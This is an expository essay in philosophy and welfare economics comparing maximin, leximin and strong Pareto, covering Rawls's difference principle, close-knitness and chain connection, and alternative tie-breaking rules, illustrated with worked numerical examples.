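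Some egalitarians claim that inequality is bad *for* the worse-off, apart from its effects. If that were true, Ann could not stay at 1 while Bob rose to 9. Parfit replies that if people in America had been better off than people in Europe before anyone crossed the Atlantic, and the Europeans hadn't known, this would not have been bad for the Europeans. He adds that the claim wouldn't answer the objection, because levelling down can also take other things from the worse-off and leave everyone worse off.

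The debate over the Slogan matters less for maximin than it first appears to. The Slogan implies that (1, 9) is not worse than (1, 1), since it is worse for nobody, and maximin implies this too. Because (1, 9) is better for somebody, the Slogan allows it to be the better state but doesn't imply that it is. So someone can accept the Slogan in full, hold that levelling down is good in no way, and still rank the two states as equal. To reach strong Pareto, we need the further premise that a benefit to somebody is always a reason in favour of an outcome unless something counts against it. The arguments about waste and complaint support this premise directly. Temkin's counterexamples don't refute it, because a murderer's happiness may be a case in which something counts against the benefit, namely that it is undeserved. Nobody has raised that objection to Bob's gain by suggesting that he deserves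 to stay at 1.

Other egalitarians avoid the dispute by making equality a matter of how we ought to treat people. On such views, which Parfit calls Deontic, inequality is not bad as a state of affairs. Some of them hold that people who are worse off through no fault of their own have a claim to be raised to the others' level, but no claim that the others be brought down. On this view, Ann has no objection to Bob's gain if nothing can be done for her.

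### Equality wherever Pareto is silent

One compromise is to rank outcomes by strong Pareto whenever it applies and by equality otherwise. In *On the possibility of Paretian egalitarianism* (2004), the economist Bertil Tungodden and the philosopher Peter Vallentyne found that some versions of this compromise are incoherent, and that the coherent ones share leximin's "monomaniacal focus" on the worst-off person affected.

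The simplest version already fails with two people. Suppose (1, 5) and (5, 1) are more equal than (1, 9) and (9, 1), as everyone would agree.

- (1, 9) is better than (1, 5) by strong Pareto.
- (1, 5) is better than (9, 1) because Ann prefers one and Bob the other, so equality decides.
- (9, 1) is better than (5, 1) by strong Pareto.
- (5, 1) is better than (1, 9) because equality decides again.

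The ranking has gone in a circle, so (1, 9) would be better than itself.

The repair is to let equality decide only when neither state is better by strong Pareto, even after the two people swap levels. Equality then no longer decides between (1, 9) and (5, 1), because swapping the levels in (1, 9) gives (9, 1), which is better than (5, 1) by strong Pareto. This rule still leads to maximin's ranking whenever two states have different minima. To rank (3, 6) against (2, 10), for example, we can pick any number between their minima, say 2.5, and consider (2.5, 2.5). Everyone is better off in (3, 6) than in (2.5, 2.5), so strong Pareto favours (3, 6). Neither (2.5, 2.5) nor (2, 10) is better than the other by strong Pareto, even after a swap, so equality decides and favours (2.5, 2.5). By transitivity, (3, 6) is better than (2, 10).

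The same steps work for any number of people. If the lowest level in X is higher than the lowest level in Y, there is always a perfectly equal state between those two levels. X is better than this equal state by Pareto. The equal state is better than Y by Pareto if nobody in Y is above it, or by equality if somebody is.

An egalitarian who accepts strong Pareto thus reaches maximin by a reasonable argument, but only for states with different minima. When the minima are equal, as in (1, 9) and (1, 5), strong Pareto ranks the first state higher, while maximin ranks them equally. The argument doesn't support maximin's neutrality between these two states, because it assumes strong Pareto, which rules that neutrality out.

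It's also doubtful whether equality contributes much to the argument. Compare (1.9, 2.1, 2.1, 2.1) with (2, 2, 50, 500). Surely the first profile is more equal, and Pareto is silent, so under the rule the first is better. But by the argument in the last paragraphs, with 1.95 as the number in between, the second is better. The rule is consistent only if we deny that four people within 0.2 units of each other are more equal than two people at 2, one at 50 and one at 500. Anyone who finds that denial incredible must let equality decide fewer cases, or weigh it against other things as Moderates do. Either way, a concern for equality combined with strong Pareto doesn't inevitably lead to judging profiles by their worst-off person.

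### Does maximin rank justice only?

A defender of maximin can reply that Bob's gain is good but not a matter of justice. On this view, maximin ranks states by how just they are. If nothing could be done for Ann, (1, 1) and (1, 9) are both just, and the reason to prefer (1, 9) is efficiency or benevolence, so a society that turned down Bob's gain would be foolish and perhaps unkind, but not unjust.

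This reply makes the examples much less troubling. It also gives up maximin as a guide to action, because the overall ranking, which includes efficiency, now places (1, 9) above (1, 1). Maximin remains one part of the overall judgment, but the planner with the shorter tax code can no longer appeal to it alone.

However, strong Pareto alone is not enough to break all the ties in the combined ranking. Suppose we rank states by their minimum, break ties by strong Pareto, and treat any remaining pair as equally good. Take three states for Ann, Bob and Carol.

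| State | Ann | Bob | Carol |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | 1 | 5 | 9 |
| Y | 1 | 9 | 6 |
| Z | 1 | 6 | 10 |

X, Y and Z all have a minimum of 1. Bob does better in Y than in X and Carol does worse, so X and Y tie. Bob also does better in Y than in Z and Carol does worse, so Y and Z tie. Transitivity would then require X and Z to tie, but Bob and Carol are both better off in Z, so the combined rule is not an ordering. A pluralist who says that efficiency breaks the ties must also say how to weigh gains against losses above the minimum, for example by comparing sums, which gives Z 17, Y 16 and X 15, or by comparing the second worst-off person, as leximin does.

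One may also doubt that justice has no bearing here. Suppose a clinic has a single dose of a drug that would help only Bob and will be useless tomorrow. If the doctor pours it away, Ann is no better off. It seems too weak to call the doctor merely inefficient, because Bob has been wronged and could reasonably say that his interests counted for nothing. Defenders of the reply can answer that not every wrong is an injustice. Parfit distinguishes comparative justice, which depends on how people are treated in relation to others, from non-comparative justice, which depends only on facts about the person. The doctor who helps neither Ann nor Bob treats them alike, but Bob might still have a non-comparative claim. Part of the disagreement is over how widely to use the word "justice", which a ranking of welfare profiles cannot settle.

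A different complaint does belong to comparative justice. If the dose would suit Ann and Bob equally well, simply giving it to Bob looks arbitrary. But Parfit notes that justice may require a fair lottery when a good cannot be divided. A coin toss would treat them fairly without wasting the drug, because each would have the same chance of reaching 9.

### Wider attacks on Pareto

Hockett, a legal scholar at Cornell, rejects the Pareto principles in the form most economists use, where "better off" means "gets what he or she prefers". Anyone who ranks societies has to decide whose preferences to include and how to combine them. Hockett argues that preferences cannot settle this, because the question is what to do with preferences. The analyst needs a principle of distribution that applies to people whether they like it or not, as a speed limit applies to drivers who would rather go faster.

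A principle of fair shares can always conflict with what people want. Hockett (2007), in *The Impossibility of a Prescriptive Paretian*, concludes that no ranking meant to guide policy can be bound by weak Pareto, strong Pareto or Pareto indifference. Suppose everyone in a village, including those who would lose by it in the long run, prefers to share out water by family rank. An analyst who ranks arrangements by a principle of fair shares may have to rank that one lower, despite the unanimous preference.

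If he is right, economists need to be more careful about what goes into their profiles. But he allows for a Pareto principle when "better off" is measured by the same standard that justifies the ranking. The numbers for Ann and Bob meet this condition, since they represent how well off the two are on whatever account of welfare we think correct. So his argument gives no reason to be indifferent to Bob's rise from 1 to 9.

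The philosopher Brian Hedden finds a fault in how many writers word strong Pareto. Some say that a change is better if it is better for someone and *at least as good* for everyone else, and others say *not worse* for everyone else. These conditions differ if some lives are on a par, meaning that neither is better and they are not exactly equal. Perhaps a musician's life (M) and a judge's life (J) are on a par, and a slightly better-paid musician's life (M+) is better than M but still on a par with J.

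| State | Ann | Bob | Carol |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | M+ | J | M |
| 2 | M | M+ | J |
| 3 | J | M | M+ |

State 1 is better than state 2 for Ann, state 2 is better than state 3 for Bob, and state 3 is better than state 1 for Carol. In each comparison, the first state is not worse for the other two people. The "not worse" version of the principle therefore implies that each state is better than the next, and state 3 better than state 1, so Hedden concludes that this version is false. The "at least as good" version produces no such cycle, because J is not at least as good as M+. The two versions are equivalent when welfare is represented by numbers, since any two numbers are either equal or one is higher. The flaw in the "not worse" version doesn't help a defender of maximin, because Ann's welfare is exactly the same in (1, 1) and (1, 9).

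In *Against Equality and Priority*, Huemer (2012) combines a Pareto premise with two others to reach conclusions that go far beyond strong Pareto. His premises are that a world is better if it is better for everyone who exists in either world, that a world is better if it has higher total and average welfare and no more inequality, and that "better than" is transitive. He concludes that equality has no intrinsic value, and that a benefit to a badly off person adds no more to the value of a world than an equal benefit to anybody else. Someone who gives priority to the worst-off has good reason to resist the second premise. It implies, for example, that (2, 10, 10, 10) is better than (3, 3, 3, 11), since the totals are 32 and 20 and the gaps between all pairs add up to 24 in both. Maximin ranks them the other way, because the worst-off person has 2 in the first profile and 3 in the other. Strong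 Pareto does not commit anyone to Huemer's conclusions, since leximin satisfies strong Pareto and gives the worst-off absolute priority.

### Do people accept unequal gains?

Beckman, Zheng and colleagues (2002), in *Envy, malice and Pareto efficiency*, had laboratory subjects decide on Pareto gains, which benefit someone and harm nobody. They used a statistical model to estimate how far envy and malice influenced the decisions. In some cases 60% opposed the gains. Opposition varied strongly between countries and with the subject's own position relative to others. It fell to 10% overall when subjects decided behind a veil of ignorance.

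The size of the drop suggests that most opposition came from people's concern for their own place in the ranking, not from a considered view about inequality. Someone who opposes a gain only when they know it will go to somebody else is probably not applying a principle of justice. The 10% who still opposed the gains are harder to dismiss, because not knowing one's position removes the most obvious motive for envy.

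Earlier evidence that people destroy value often came from games in which they might have been retaliating. In the ultimatum game, for instance, one player proposes how to split some money, and if the other refuses, both get nothing. A refusal may be a punishment for a mean offer. Fisman, Kariv and Markovits (2005), in *Pareto Damaging Behaviors*, removed this motive by using dictator games, in which one person alone chooses the payoffs for both.

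In one experiment, choosers picked from a set of possible payoffs shaped like a staircase. On one side of a step, they could lower the other person's payoff while keeping their own fixed, and on the other side they could lower their own while keeping the other's fixed. The efficient choices, at the corners, were substantially unequal, so a chooser who wanted more equal payoffs might have to throw money away. Both kinds of waste were frequent. Whenever choosers lowered their own payoff this way, inequality fell, so they did it only when they were ahead. Envy can hardly explain this, which looks more like a willingness to pay for equality even if nobody else gains.

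These choices are about money, though, and strong Pareto is about welfare. If Ann is unhappy to see Bob get more, a payment to Bob that leaves her money unchanged lowers her welfare, so her refusal is consistent with strong Pareto. Someone who gives up money because being ahead feels uncomfortable may also be better off with less. The experiments also offer little support for maximin, which gives a person no reason to support or oppose a harmless gain to someone above the minimum. Those who threw money away to narrow a gap acted as if the gap were bad, which is the egalitarian view of (1, 9). The large majority behind the veil chose as strong Pareto recommends.

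## How did Rawls deal with the problem?

Rawls thought that the problem would hardly ever arise in a real society. In *A Theory of Justice* he assumes that when the prospects of the better-off change, those of the worst-off change too, for better or worse, so no reform helps the rich and leaves the poorest where they were. He also states a lexical rule for societies in which this assumption fails, though he doesn't expect anyone to need it. In some passages of the same chapter, he is stricter about unequal gains than maximin requires.

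### Efficiency alone cannot choose

Rawls has the people in the original position accept Pareto efficiency as their test of whether social arrangements are efficient. He applies the test to the rules of the basic structure and measures gains and losses by the prospects of representative persons.

Many sets of rules can be efficient. Serfdom may be efficient if every serious reform would make the landowners worse off, and a system of free labour may be efficient if any change would make the free labourers worse off. We can't determine from efficiency alone which of the two is just, so Rawls uses the difference principle to choose one of the efficient arrangements.

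Rawls generally prefers a just but inefficient distribution to an efficient but unjust one, and he accepts that reforming an unjust society may lower the prospects of some of its better-off members. He claims only that a perfectly just scheme is also efficient. The strong Pareto principle requires more, because it applies to every pair of arrangements, including pairs in which neither is perfectly just.

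### Equality unless both can gain

Rawls claims that one person's gain does not count as an improvement unless the other person gains too. This claim agrees with maximin only if the two people start out equal. He also remarks that an equal distribution is preferable unless another distribution would make both people better off.

We can test this preference for equality by comparing (3, 3) with three unequal states.

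| Unequal state | Does it make both better off than (3, 3)? | Rawls's remark favours | Maximin favours |
|---|---|---|---|
| (4, 9) | Yes | (4, 9) | (4, 9) |
| (2, 9) | No | (3, 3) | (3, 3) |
| (3, 9) | No | (3, 3) | Neither |

The two differ only in the last row, where one person gains and the other's position stays the same. Rawls's remark is stricter than maximin here because it treats the gain as a change for the worse, which violates monotonicity as well as strong Pareto. The remark also conflicts with his own graph, where (3, 3) and (3, 9) lie on the same L-shaped curve and so count as equally just.

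The same tension appears when he discusses the prospects of entrepreneurs and unskilled workers. He writes that an inequality between them is permissible only if lowering it would make the workers even worse off. That rules out (3, 9) if (3, 3) is available, because moving to (3, 3) would not make the workers worse off. But in the next paragraph he calls an arrangement perfectly just if no change in the prospects of the better-off can improve those of the worst-off. If 3 is the most the workers can have, both (3, 3) and (3, 9) meet this condition. These passages help explain why Parfit could find more than one verdict on such cases in Rawls's text.

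### The contribution curve

To show how inequality can help the worse-off, Rawls draws a curve with the prospects of the better-off class on the horizontal axis and those of the worse-off class on the vertical axis. It starts from an equal division and at first rises, because the chance of higher rewards encourages entrepreneurs to do things that also help the workers. The curve later falls, and the difference principle selects its peak.

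Otsuka (2025), in *Reciprocity, Justifiability to Each, and the Difference Principle*, reads the curve as a series of tax rates. At the start, the state taxes high earners so heavily that everyone ends up with the same income, and few people have a reason to develop or use their skills. As the rate falls, both classes gain until the peak. Further cuts still raise average income for a while, but the worse-off class loses.

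The Pareto problem arises if the top of the curve is flat, as in the case Boyer analysed. The table adds an equal starting point to that curve and compares it with two others whose tops slope a little.

| Better-off class | Worse-off class, flat top | Worse-off class, top sloping up | Worse-off class, top sloping down |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 4 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 6 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| 8 | 3 | 3.1 | 2.9 |
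| 10 | 3 | 3.2 | 2.8 |
| 12 | 2 | 2 | 2 |

With the flat top, maximin permits three arrangements, and only the one that gives the better-off class 10 is efficient. If the top slopes up or down, maximin permits only one arrangement, which is efficient. The better-off class gets 10 if the top slopes up and 6 if it slopes down, so a difference of a tenth of a unit per step for the worse-off class changes what the better-off class gets by four units.

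Rawls excludes the flat top by assuming "close-knitness", meaning that nobody's prospects can change without everyone else's changing too. *Chain connection* (Mandle 2014) stresses that they need not all change in the same direction. On the graph, close-knitness means that no curve has a flat stretch. If the curve also has a single peak, any move away from the peak harms the worse-off class, so the peak is efficient, as Rawls says. The single peak is necessary because a curve with no flat stretch could still have two equally high peaks, one where the better-off class has 6 and another where it has 10, with a dip in between. The first peak would then be inefficient.

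Close-knitness therefore makes maximin's choice of the best arrangement consistent with strong Pareto, but not its ranking of the others. Both sloping curves contain a point where the classes have 2 and 4 and another where they have 2 and 12. Strong Pareto favours the second, and maximin ranks them equally. Rawls leans towards the first. At 2 and 4, a gain to the better-off class would still help the worse-off, so he would call the arrangement just, though not the best. At 2 and 12, the better-off have so much that taking some away would help the worse-off, which he considers "a greater fault", other things being equal. So even on a close-knit curve, his judgment about imperfect societies can contradict strong Pareto.

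### What happens to the middle

With three or more classes, a reform could help the top and the bottom at the expense of the middle. Rawls's second assumption, "chain connection", excludes this. If a gain to the better-off raises the prospects of the lowest position, it also raises those of every position in between. For example, if higher rewards for entrepreneurs help unskilled workers, they also help semi-skilled ones. Chain connection does not apply to changes that don't benefit the lowest position.

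Rawls finds chain connection plausible because the basic institutions serve interests that everybody shares and offices are open to all. If giving judges and legislators more authority helps the least fortunate, it probably helps citizens in general. Where chain connection holds, every step towards the perfectly just arrangement benefits everyone.

The difference principle doesn't depend on either assumption, as Rawls notes and Mandle agrees. If they fail, we still maximize the prospects of the least advantaged, and the people above them can't block this. Efficiency doesn't require chain connection either, since a unique maximin choice is efficient whatever happens to the people in the middle.

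### The lexical difference principle

Suppose a society can choose among four arrangements, and close-knitness fails because unskilled workers are equally well off in three of them.

| Arrangement | Unskilled workers | Semi-skilled workers | Entrepreneurs |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 6 | 9 |
| B | 4 | 8 | 12 |
| C | 4 | 7 | 20 |
| D | 3 | 9 | 25 |

Maximin excludes D and permits the other three. Strong Pareto then excludes A, since B is better for two classes and worse for none, but it doesn't rank B against C. For such cases Rawls offers the lexical difference principle, which is leximin applied to social positions. We first maximize the welfare of the worst-off representative person, then, if that is equal, the welfare of the second worst-off, and so on up to the best-off. This selects B, because semi-skilled workers have 8 in B and 7 in C.

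Rawls doubted that such cases would occur. If the potential benefits to the more advantaged are significant, he wrote, "there will surely be some way" to help the less advantaged as well. In the example, entrepreneurs have 11 more units in C than in A. If the state took one unit from them in C, and only a tenth of it reached the unskilled workers, the result would be (4.1, 7, 19). This would rank above all four arrangements in the table under maximin. So the table can list every option only if no transfer would get anything to the unskilled.

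This reply is strong for income and wealth, which the state can tax and redistribute. It's weaker for goods that can't be passed on, such as a drug that helps only one patient. That weakness matters less for Rawls than for someone who applies maximin to welfare, since he compares people by primary goods, and much of what he counts is money. Small gains may also be too costly to collect and share, which may be why he speaks only of significant ones. But his reply is a claim about how economies work, so it doesn't justify ranking A and B equally if both are the best the unskilled can get.

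Van Parijs, in *Difference Principles* (2003), finds the core of Rawls's principle in the idea that the minimum of some index of advantage should be as high as possible. This idea leaves open how to break ties. Boyer argues that Rawls would break them in favour of equality. He cites a note in *Justice as Fairness* (2001), Rawls's restatement of his theory, which compares the curves of different economic systems. If two curves peak at the same height for the worse-off class, the better curve is the one whose peak lies further to the left, where the better-off class has less. In the table of four arrangements, a rule that breaks ties by the smallest gap between top and bottom selects A.

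Boyer's reason is that people who cooperate should all benefit, and that someone who gains nothing while others get richer is being exploited. But in the flat-topped case, the worse-off class has 3 instead of the 1 it would have under equal division, so it has already gained a good deal from cooperation, and only the last steps bring it nothing. Boyer also concedes that people behind the veil of ignorance would accept these steps, since each might turn out to be one of those who gain. Rawls wrote passages that support each way of treating ties, and he probably never settled the matter because he thought little depended on it.

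Tungodden and Vallentyne (2006), in *Who are the least advantaged?*, point out that Rawls meant the least advantaged to be a group and allowed some adding up of benefits within it. This would soften one of the odder results of maximin, because if two people are equally destitute and only one of them gains, the group's average rises and the gain counts as an improvement.

However, Tungodden and Vallentyne prove that the group version stays close to leximin if the group's boundary depends on how well off other people are. Suppose the group is everyone below the average. Suppose also that one state is more just than another if, among the people who are in the group in either state, it is better for someone and worse for nobody. We can then rank four profiles for Ann, Bob and Carol.

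- (2, 3, 4) is more just than (1.5, 1.9, 100), because Ann and Bob are both better off and Carol is above the average in both.
- (1.5, 1.9, 100) is more just than (1.4, 1.9, 1.9), because Ann is better off, Bob is equally well off and Carol is again above the average.
- (1.4, 1.9, 1.9) is more just than (1, 99, 99), because only Ann is below the average in either, and she is better off in the first.

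Unless the ranking is cyclic, (1, 99, 99) can't be more just than (2, 3, 4), however much Bob and Carol gain. Defining the worst-off group by a fixed poverty line avoids this result, because the group then doesn't grow when somebody else becomes very rich.

### The most equal efficient arrangement

Shenoy and Martin wanted a version of the difference principle that didn't seem to depend on the maximin rule for choice under uncertainty. Their rule picks the most equal efficient distribution, meaning the one with the smallest gap between the best-off and worst-off classes. A short proof shows that this rule matches maximin for two classes, with the lexical rule breaking any ties. Let a be the maximin choice and b the most equal efficient distribution, with the better-off class listed first.

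1. a₂ ≥ b₂, because a gives the worse-off class the most it can have.
2. a₁ − a₂ ≥ b₁ − b₂, because a is efficient and no efficient distribution has a smaller gap than b.
3. Adding these two lines gives a₁ ≥ b₁.

Both classes are therefore at least as well off in a as in b. If either were better off in a, b would not be efficient, so a and b are the same.

With more classes, the same steps show that the top and bottom classes do at least as well in a as in b, but the middle might do worse. Shenoy and Martin use chain connection to rule this out. Their formal definition is that if the top and bottom classes are each at least as well off in one distribution as in another, so is every class in between. This is slightly stronger than Rawls's version, since it also covers changes that leave the bottom class where it was.

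Without chain connection, maximin and the rule based on efficiency and equality can disagree. Suppose the options, from the lowest class to the highest, are (4, 5, 12) and (3, 8, 9). Both are efficient. Maximin selects the first because its lowest class has 4 rather than 3. The other rule selects the second because the gap between its top and bottom classes is 6 rather than 8.

Shenoy and Martin reply that chain connection holds in a just society and that Rawls is committed to it. But Rawls calls it only likely, and he insists that the least advantaged come first even where it fails. His principle therefore favours (4, 5, 12) in this example, and Shenoy and Martin's rule is a different principle that coincides with his under favourable conditions.

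Arrow had attacked the assumption in 1973. He took Rawls to mean that raising the prospects of the more advantaged continuously improves those of the worst-off, and called this "clearly false". A government can cut both welfare payments and income tax for high earners, which benefits the rich at the expense of the poor. He thought equal opportunity wouldn't prevent such conflicts, because biological and cultural inheritance and luck would still make people unequal. He added that if the assumption were true, maximin and utilitarianism would recommend the same policies, and Rawls's distinctions between them would not matter.

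Shenoy and Martin answer that Arrow confused two assumptions, close-knitness and chain connection. He called his target "close-knittedness", but close-knitness allows one class to gain while another loses. Chain connection doesn't exclude his example either, because it applies only when the poorest gain, and in his example they lose. They also point out that Rawls qualified the passage Arrow relied on by saying the improvement continues up to a certain point. This seems right, since a contribution curve with a peak must have a falling side, and Arrow's tax cut is on that side.

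They also reject his claim about utilitarianism. If the options are (4, 6, 10) and (3, 9, 20), listed from the lowest class to the highest, chain connection holds because neither option is at least as good as the other for both the top and the bottom. Maximin selects the first option, but the sum of welfare is 20 in the first and 32 in the second. Rawls wrote in 1971 that, given his special assumptions, the difference principle had the same practical consequences as average utility. In the revised edition, he claims only "somewhat similar" consequences.

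Arrow's doubt about harmony between classes still gives some reason to question the claim that gains at the top usually spread. But that claim concerns the middle classes and the rising side of the curve. The difference principle forbids Arrow's tax cut whether or not chain connection holds.

### Starting from equality

In *Justice as Fairness*, Rawls gives the curve a larger role. The parties start from equal division and move along the curve as long as both classes gain. They stop at the peak, the first efficient point they reach, because any further step would benefit one class at the other's expense. Rawls takes stopping there to express reciprocity between the classes.

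Otsuka objects that the points on the curve correspond to tax rates, and nothing justifies considering high rates before low ones. We could compare equal division directly with the point that maximizes average income while keeping everyone above a decent minimum. On the curve Rawls draws, both classes prefer that point to equality, and moving from there to the peak would harm the better-off class. So the fact that the peak improves on equality doesn't by itself favour it over other efficient points, and Rawls needs a separate reason for giving the worse-off priority.

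The philosopher G. A. Cohen attacked a related argument that the political philosopher Brian Barry had drawn from Rawls's work. In *The Pareto Argument for Inequality* (1995), Cohen notes that even egalitarians have often found it irresistible. *The Pareto Argument for Inequality Revisited* (Fisher and McClennen, 2011) sets it out in two stages. The first is that the starting point should be equal, because differences in talent are morally arbitrary. The second is that it would be irrational to stay at equality if an unequal arrangement would make everyone better off.

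Cohen argues that the two stages don't fit together. If talent is too arbitrary to justify unequal shares at the start, it's hard to see why the talented may justly end up with more. He asks whether the gains could be shared equally instead. Suppose two classes of the same size have 1 each under equality and 3 and 6 under the unequal arrangement. If the talented worked just as hard for equal pay, each class could have 4.5. Both would be better off than at the start, and maximin ranks this above (3, 6). It is unavailable only because the talented won't work as hard without the extra reward. Cohen's argument is therefore about what should count as feasible when we draw the contribution curve.

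Fisher and McClennen reply that the argument permits only the most equal of the Pareto-optimal arrangements, and that anyone who preferred the original equality to that arrangement would turn down a gain for everyone, including themselves. This may show that the unequal arrangement is rational to accept, but Cohen can still ask whether it is just.

Neither side settles what to do when only some people gain. Fisher and McClennen count an arrangement as optimal if no other is better for everyone. On the flat-topped curve, the most equal such arrangement gives the classes 3 and 6. Shenoy and Martin also exclude any arrangement that can be improved for one class without harming the other, so their rule selects 3 and 10. Moving from 3 and 6 to 3 and 10 brings the worse-off class nothing, so an argument that relies on everyone having a reason to move gives that class no reason to accept or refuse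 the change.

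## How does leximin count every gain?

When maximin ranks two states as equal, leximin compares the second worst-off person in each, continuing up to the best-off if necessary. To apply it, we sort each profile from lowest to highest and compare the two lists place by place from the bottom. The state with the higher number at the first difference is better. If the lists are identical, the states are equally good.

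Suppose Ann, Bob and Carol have (5, 1, 9) in one state and (1, 9, 4) in another. The sorted lists are (1, 5, 9) and (1, 4, 9), so leximin ranks the first state higher, because 5 is more than 4. The 5 is Ann's and the 4 is Carol's, since leximin compares places in the sorted lists rather than particular people.

Let x₍ₖ₎ be the k-th lowest number in profile x. Leximin ranks x above y exactly when there is a place r such that x₍ᵣ₎ > y₍ᵣ₎ and x₍ₖ₎ = y₍ₖ₎ for every k below r. Sen gave this definition in 1976 and credited the rule to his own 1970 book and Rawls's 1971 book. He shortened "lexicographic maximin" to "leximin" for brevity. "Lexicographic" refers to dictionaries, which order words by the first letter that differs.

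Leximin is a social welfare ordering, since it is complete and transitive. It is complete because any two lists either have a first difference or are identical. To see that it is transitive, suppose x beats y with a first difference at place r, and y beats z with a first difference at place s. Then x and z agree at every place before the smaller of r and s, and x is higher at that place, so x beats z.

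Leximin never reverses a strict preference of maximin, because if the minima differ, the lists differ in their first entry. It only breaks maximin's ties, and it breaks all of them except those between profiles that contain the same numbers in a different order. Anonymity requires those profiles to be tied.

### Why strong Pareto holds

If nobody is worse off in y than in x and somebody is better off, leximin ranks y above x. For any k, the k people with the lowest levels in y each have at most y₍ₖ₎, the kth-lowest level in y, and they have no more than that in x. So at least k people in x are at or below y₍ₖ₎, which means that x₍ₖ₎ cannot be higher than y₍ₖ₎. This holds for every k, so y's list is at least as high as x's at every place. The lists can't be identical, because total welfare is higher in y, so y's list is higher at the first place where they differ.

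The table shows where the difference appears for some gains that maximin ignores.

| Before | Who gains | After, sorted | First difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 5, 9) | Bob, 10 units | (1, 9, 15) | Second place, 9 against 5 |
| (1, 5, 9) | Carol, 10 units | (1, 5, 19) | Third place, 19 against 9 |
| (1, 1, 9) | Ann, 10 units | (1, 9, 11) | Second place, 9 against 1 |
| (1, 1, 9) | Carol, 10 units | (1, 1, 19) | Third place, 19 against 9 |

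If one person gains and nobody else's welfare changes, the deciding place is the number of people who were at or below that person's old level. In (1, 1, 9), two people are at or below Ann's level of 1, so her gain appears at the second place. If a thousand people are equally destitute and aid reaches only one of them, the gain appears at the thousandth place, and leximin still ranks the result higher.

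Rawls saw an advantage in the difference principle: once we know which position is lowest, we need no further comparisons between people. Leximin gives up part of this advantage, because a planner may have to rank everyone from worst off to best off. But leximin still compares only levels, so its results stay the same if we stretch everyone's scale in the same way.

### Would any tie-break do?

Researchers on fair division often use leximin to break maximin's ties, and *Settling the Score* (2023), a paper on dividing a budget among several uses, describes the practice as standard. But other rules also satisfy strong Pareto.

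The most modest rival to leximin is maximin with ties broken only by strong Pareto. It can't rank (1, 6, 2) against (1, 2, 5), because Bob does better in the first and Carol does better in the second. If we call the two equal, transitivity fails, as it did for the combined rule for justice and efficiency. The distribution (1, 5, 2) would also equal (1, 2, 5), so transitivity would make it equal to (1, 6, 2), but it is worse because Bob has less and nobody has more.

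Anonymity makes (1, 2, 5) exactly as good as (1, 5, 2), and strong Pareto ranks (1, 6, 2) above (1, 5, 2), so (1, 6, 2) is better than (1, 2, 5). Sen calls this combined principle the grading principle of justice and credits it to the philosopher Patrick Suppes. In effect, it applies strong Pareto to the sorted lists.

The grading principle still doesn't rank (1, 2, 9) against (1, 3, 5), because the second number is higher in (1, 3, 5) and the third is higher in (1, 2, 9). Treating the two as equal fails as before, since (1, 2, 8) would also tie with (1, 3, 5) but is worse than (1, 2, 9). A complete ordering needs a rule for weighing one unit for Bob against four units for Carol.

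Another rival ignores everyone whose welfare is the same in both states and applies maximin to the rest. *Conjoint axiomatization of Min, DiscriMin and LexiMin* (Fortemps and Pirlot, 2004) calls it DiscriMin, and in welfare economics Salvador Barberà and Matthew Jackson introduced it as the "protective criterion". To compare (1, 2, 9) with (1, 3, 5), we leave out Ann, who has 1 in both, and compare Bob's 2 with his 3, so the second profile is better. DiscriMin satisfies strong Pareto because if nobody loses, everyone left in the comparison has gained.

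Fortemps and Pirlot prove that DiscriMin is equivalent to a rule that F. A. Behringer called "No Reason for Regret". Under that rule, a state is better if somebody gains and everyone who loses still ends up above the gainer's starting level. Moving from (1, 2, 9) to (1, 3, 5) is therefore an improvement, because Bob gains and Carol, who falls from 9 to 5, is still above Bob's original 2.

The drawback of DiscriMin is that its ties are not transitive. Multiplying an example from Fortemps and Pirlot by ten gives the profiles (8, 4), (4, 5) and (5, 4). The first ties with the second, and the second ties with the third, because in each pair both people's levels differ and the lowest level is 4 in both profiles. But (8, 4) is better than (5, 4), since only the first person's level differs. Leximin agrees with DiscriMin whenever DiscriMin ranks one state above another, and it handles DiscriMin's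 ties consistently. *Refinements of the maximin approach to decision-making in fuzzy environment* relates the two rules in this way for problems where the numbers measure how well an option satisfies several requirements.

### Breaking ties by the sum

A planner could also rank states by the minimum and break ties by total welfare. This ordering is complete, transitive and anonymous. It satisfies strong Pareto because a gain that harms nobody can't lower the minimum and always raises the total. It ranks (1, 2, 9) above (1, 3, 5) because the totals are 12 and 9, whereas leximin ranks (1, 3, 5) higher.

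Housing cooperatives in Uruguay use a rule of this kind to share out apartments, without prices, among the families who helped to build them. *Rawlsian Assignments* (Demeulemeester and Pereyra, 2026) explains the rule. Each family ranks all the apartments. The rule keeps only the assignments in which the family with the worst result gets an apartment as high on its list as possible. Among these it picks the one with the highest total score, where a family's kth choice scores n − k points and n is the number of families. A random draw breaks any ties.

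Sakamoto (2020), in *Equity Principles and Interpersonal Comparison of Well-being*, defines a family of rules that includes both leximin and the minimum followed by the sum. To define a rule, we divide the places in the sorted list into consecutive groups and add up the levels in each group with suitable weights. The better outcome is the one with the larger sum in the lowest group where the sums differ. If every group has one place, the rule is leximin. If the lowest place is one group and all the others form a second group with equal weights, the rule compares the minimum first and then the sum. All the rules in the family satisfy strong Pareto and anonymity, so we need other grounds to choose among them.

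One objection to the sum is that its ranking, like utilitarianism's, can change when we apply the same order-preserving change to everyone's welfare scale. If 1 and 2 stay the same but 3, 5 and 9 become 6, 7 and 10, the total for (1, 2, 9) becomes 13 and the total for (1, 3, 5) becomes 14, so (1, 3, 5) comes out ahead. A planner who chose maximin because only welfare levels are comparable therefore can't use this tie-break, though a planner who can also compare welfare differences can.

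The sum tie-break also lets a person unaffected by the choice change the verdict, and this point is harder to answer. In the next table, Ann has the same welfare in both options, and Bob and Carol face the same choice in each row.

| Ann's level | Option 1 | Option 2 | Minimum, then sum | Leximin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 2, 9) | (1, 3, 5) | Option 1, with 12 against 9 | Option 2 |
| 4 | (4, 2, 9) | (4, 3, 5) | Option 2, with a minimum of 3 against 2 | Option 2 |

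When Ann is at 4, Bob is the worst-off person, and a one-unit gain to him outweighs any gain to Carol. When Ann is at 1, Bob is second worst-off, and a one-unit gain to him counts no more than a one-unit gain to Carol. Bob's and Carol's own situations are the same in both cases, so it is hard to see why Ann's misfortune should make Bob's claim against Carol so much weaker.

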